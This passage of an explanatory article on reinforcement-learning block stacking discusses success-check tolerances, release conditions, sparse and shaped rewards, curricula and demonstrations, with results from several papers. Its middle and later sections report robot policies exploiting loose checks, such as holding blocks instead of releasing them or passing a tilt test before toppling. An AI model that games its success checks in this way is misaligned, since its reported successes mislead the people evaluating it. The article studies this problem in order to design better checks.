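| 4 blocks, reward per block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
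| 6 blocks, reward per block | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

The six-block figures come from one training run per method. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) later solved a similar set of tasks without demonstrations.

These rates depend on a loose check. Its tolerance equals the width of a block, so in principle it accepts the same pair of leaning cubes as stable_worldmodel's check, scaled up to 5 cm. It also doesn't require the robot to let go of the block. Release was difficult even for the human demonstrators, who discarded more than half of their recordings because they had knocked the tower over while letting go.

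A policy trained with the same tolerance did exploit the lack of a release condition. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, found that their robot learned to hold the top two blocks in place instead of releasing them. Their success check used only block positions at the last step, so it would have counted the held tower. They added a reward term to make the hand move away from a finished tower, but the success check still had no release condition. According to the paper, the penalty applies when the hand is more than 10 cm away, which is presumably the wrong way round.

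Li and colleagues made tall towers easier to learn by adding one block each time the policy mastered the current number. A graph network trained this way built six-block towers in 75% of attempts after 30 million steps, while Nair and colleagues had needed 2.3 billion steps to reach 32%. Training on six blocks from the start failed, and an ordinary network failed even with the gradual schedule.

*robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports training results for the nine tasks in its collection. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, solved three of them in 500 rounds of training, but not stacking. An alignment tolerance can't be the reason, because robosuite's stacking check doesn't have one. The results are also hard to interpret because they show total reward rather than success, and a policy can earn much of the shaped reward without letting go of the cube.

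### Stacking with sparse rewards in 2025 and 2026

A sparse reward alone fails even on tasks easier than stacking. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it led to 0% success at pushing and pulling a cube in ManiSkill and 1% at picking one up. ManiSkill's hand-written shaped rewards led to success rates of 93% to 96%.

A policy can now learn to stack from a sparse reward with the help of one demonstration. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) trained policies this way on 14 ManiSkill tasks, including StackCube, and average success came close to 100% within an hour. Episodes first start near the end of the demonstration, where little of the task remains. As the policy succeeds, the starting point moves back towards the beginning, and training then spreads to new arrangements of the objects.

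This method automates an idea that Popov and colleagues tried in 2017 and runs it in many simulations at once. It worked almost as well when Choi and colleagues withheld the demonstrator's motor commands and kept only the recorded states. StackCube's conditions for release and rest evidently don't prevent learning from a sparse reward when episodes start in the right places.

*Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) takes its starting states from the policy's earlier successes and restarts some episodes just before the step that currently fails most often. This raised success by 9.3 percentage points on a cabinet task and by 2.2 points on a factory task where the policy already did well. Such methods need a simulator that can restore any saved state.

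For large pretrained networks, precision seems to be a bigger part of the difficulty. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two such networks on StackCube and tested each version on 300 episodes.

| Pretrained network | Imitation of 100 demonstrations | Then sparse-reward training | Then shaped-reward training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.0% | 64.0% | 92.7% |
| π0.5 | 26.3% | 72.3% | 80.7% |

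The shaped reward covers reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Removing it from the placing stage alone cut success by more than 20%, a larger loss than removing it from reaching or grasping. All runs had the same limit of 600,000 steps, so part of the sparse reward's disadvantage may come from slower learning, and longer training would remove that part.

Shaped rewards don't guarantee success either. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) left out StackCube for one robot arm because soft actor-critic failed to learn it in a million steps with ManiSkill's shaped reward. Ghugare and colleagues tested six algorithms with shaped rewards in BuilderBench, and none succeeded once the structures became large and complex enough.

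### Experiments that change only the strictness

No published experiment seems to have trained the same stacking policy under several tolerances, or with and without a rest condition, and compared the results. The stacking studies above change the reward, the starting states or the algorithm instead. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

In *LapGym* (2023), a set of simulated surgery tasks, a policy reached about 95% success with a threshold of 5 mm and about 40% with 2 mm. If 95% of two-dimensional errors are below 5 mm, the bell-curve formula gives a σ of about 2 mm and predicts 38% success at 2 mm, close to the observed 40%. The policy may therefore have been equally precise under both thresholds, with more of its attempts counted as failures under the stricter one. With only two thresholds, the match could also be a coincidence.

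*Improved Reinforcement Learning Coordinated Control of a Mobile Manipulator using Joint Clamping* (2021) tested trained policies at several fixed tolerances. The baseline reached its goal in 72% of attempts with a 50 cm tolerance, did worse as the tolerance shrank, and never succeeded below 10 cm. Because the policies were already trained, these results don't measure how stricter checks during training affect learning.

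A looser check can also make learning harder. *Wish you were here* (2021), a study of dexterous manipulation, derived its success threshold from demonstrations. A threshold that was too tight missed real successes and hurt learning, while one that was too loose rewarded false successes, which could slow learning and leave the final policy worse. The toy model omits this effect because it counts only how often reward arrives, not whether the rewarded state is useful.

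The missing stacking experiment is to train policies on StackCube with tolerances of 33, 20, 10 and 5 mm, five times each. At the speed that Choi and colleagues report, this training would take only roughly 20 hours on one graphics card. Scoring every policy at all four tolerances would show whether a strict limit produces more precise placements or only slower learning.

### Tightening the check during training

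A designer can start with a loose limit and tighten it as the policy improves, because a strict limit does little to hinder an accurate policy. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that a simulated arm learned to reach targets more efficiently when the required accuracy varied at random than when it was always high. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) gradually tightened the tolerance during training. Learning was faster and the final policies were better with both sparse and shaped rewards.

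The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes DexPBT, a system that multiplies its tolerance by 0.9 whenever the policy has had enough successes, lowering it from 0.075 to 0.01 in about 20 steps. In the toy model, the whole change would make random success 56 times less likely, but each step makes it only 19% less likely. The same rule would lower StackCube's limit from 33 mm to 10 mm in 12 steps.

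The process can stall before it reaches the target tolerance. In the mobile-manipulator study, the program adjusted the tolerance automatically towards 5 cm, but the baseline was still at 10 cm after 60 million steps. A designer who reports success at the current tolerance without checking its value could mistake a loose result for a strict one. If the early check doesn't require the robot to release the object, the policy may also learn to hold on and have to unlearn this later.

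Conditions for release and rest can also come later in training. In *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026), a robot first learns to push an object to its goal. A final stage then adds reward terms for the object being at rest and the arm no longer touching it.

Introducing such terms too early can hinder learning. According to the dexterity survey, RotateIt, which turns objects in a robot hand, had to phase in its penalty on unwanted rotation because the full penalty taught the policy only to hold the object still. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) found a similar effect on ManiSkill tasks. Giving secondary objectives a weight of 0.25 from the start lowered success substantially, while adding them after the policy had learned the task kept success at 100%. At a weight of 0.75, success ended near zero with both approaches.

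A rest condition inside a sparse check is safer in this respect because it withholds reward while the cube is moving but does not penalise the movements needed to stack it.

### Relying on demonstrations

Demonstrations remove most of the difficulty that a strict check adds to learning, because they give the policy examples that earn the reward. The policy can also learn the demonstrator's habits. If a person usually leaves the upper cube 15 mm off centre and the check accepts it, a sparse reward does not favour a better placement.

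Nair and colleagues trained a policy to copy a demonstrated action only when that action's estimated future reward was higher than that of the action the policy would have chosen. This filter guards against clumsy demonstrations, but the estimates are based on the same success check, so a centred cube scores no higher than a precarious one unless the precarious one tends to fall.

If the success check has no release condition, starting episodes near the end of a demonstration can let the policy collect its reward without learning to release the cube. The demonstrator lets go and withdraws last, so the check may already pass in a starting state where the fingers still hold the cube. Nair and colleagues also found that such starts inflated the policy's estimates of future reward, and success with three blocks fell from 99% to 89%.

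### Putting a strict test under a shaped reward

Another option is to keep the final test strict from the beginning and use a shaped reward to guide the policy toward passing it. StackCube-v1 and the variant in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* both do this. However, a stricter tolerance can give the policy more incentive to keep holding the cube.

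On the less favourable of the earlier estimates for StackCube, letting go is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 79% of the time. Suppose the robot holds the cube exactly in the centre, but letting go shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A 10 mm limit would accept 86% of the releases, so letting go would still be worthwhile, but a 5 mm limit would accept 39%, and the policy would do better to keep holding.

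Xu and colleagues use a form of shaping that avoids this. They define a progress score Φ between 0 and 1 and change the reward at each step to

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The policy earns reward by moving towards the goal and loses it by moving away again. If it stays where it is, it loses a little reward because γ is below 1. The only large reward left is therefore the one for final success.

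*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-time reward for each new stage completed in the right order and a continuous score for recent movement. On StackCube, the resulting policy passed the check at some point in 98% of episodes and still passed at the end in 95%. With ManiSkill's own shaped reward, the figures were 73% and 52%. The one-time rewards may explain why so few stacks were lost, but the continuous score and its thresholds, which the team fitted to successful robot trajectories, also differed from ManiSkill's reward.

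Better shaping can't fix a final test that is too loose. In another of Atasever and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to stand a peg upright. The test allowed a tilt of up to 15.9 degrees, but the peg tips over beyond 11.8 degrees. The policy passed the test at some point in 59% of episodes, but at the end in only 5%.

### Using different checks for training and evaluation

A stricter evaluation check doesn't make learning harder if the training check stays loose. Lee and colleagues used separate definitions of a stack for training and evaluation in their work on irregular shapes. The StackCube variant in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes* instead varies when episodes end. Training episodes end at the first success or after 50 steps, while evaluation episodes run for 100 steps whether or not the check has passed.

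The weakness is that the stricter requirement has no effect on training. A policy that trains with a 33 mm limit and settles on placements 15 mm off centre will fail a 10 mm evaluation however long training continues. Choosing the saved version of the policy that scores best on the strict check helps a little, provided the reported score then comes from new episodes.

A designer can also make the training check stricter than the evaluation check. A policy that has learned to place cubes within 10 mm has a margin when the evaluation allows 20 mm, which helps if real placements are less accurate than simulated ones. The stricter training check makes learning harder, but tightening the limit gradually or using a demonstration can reduce the difficulty.
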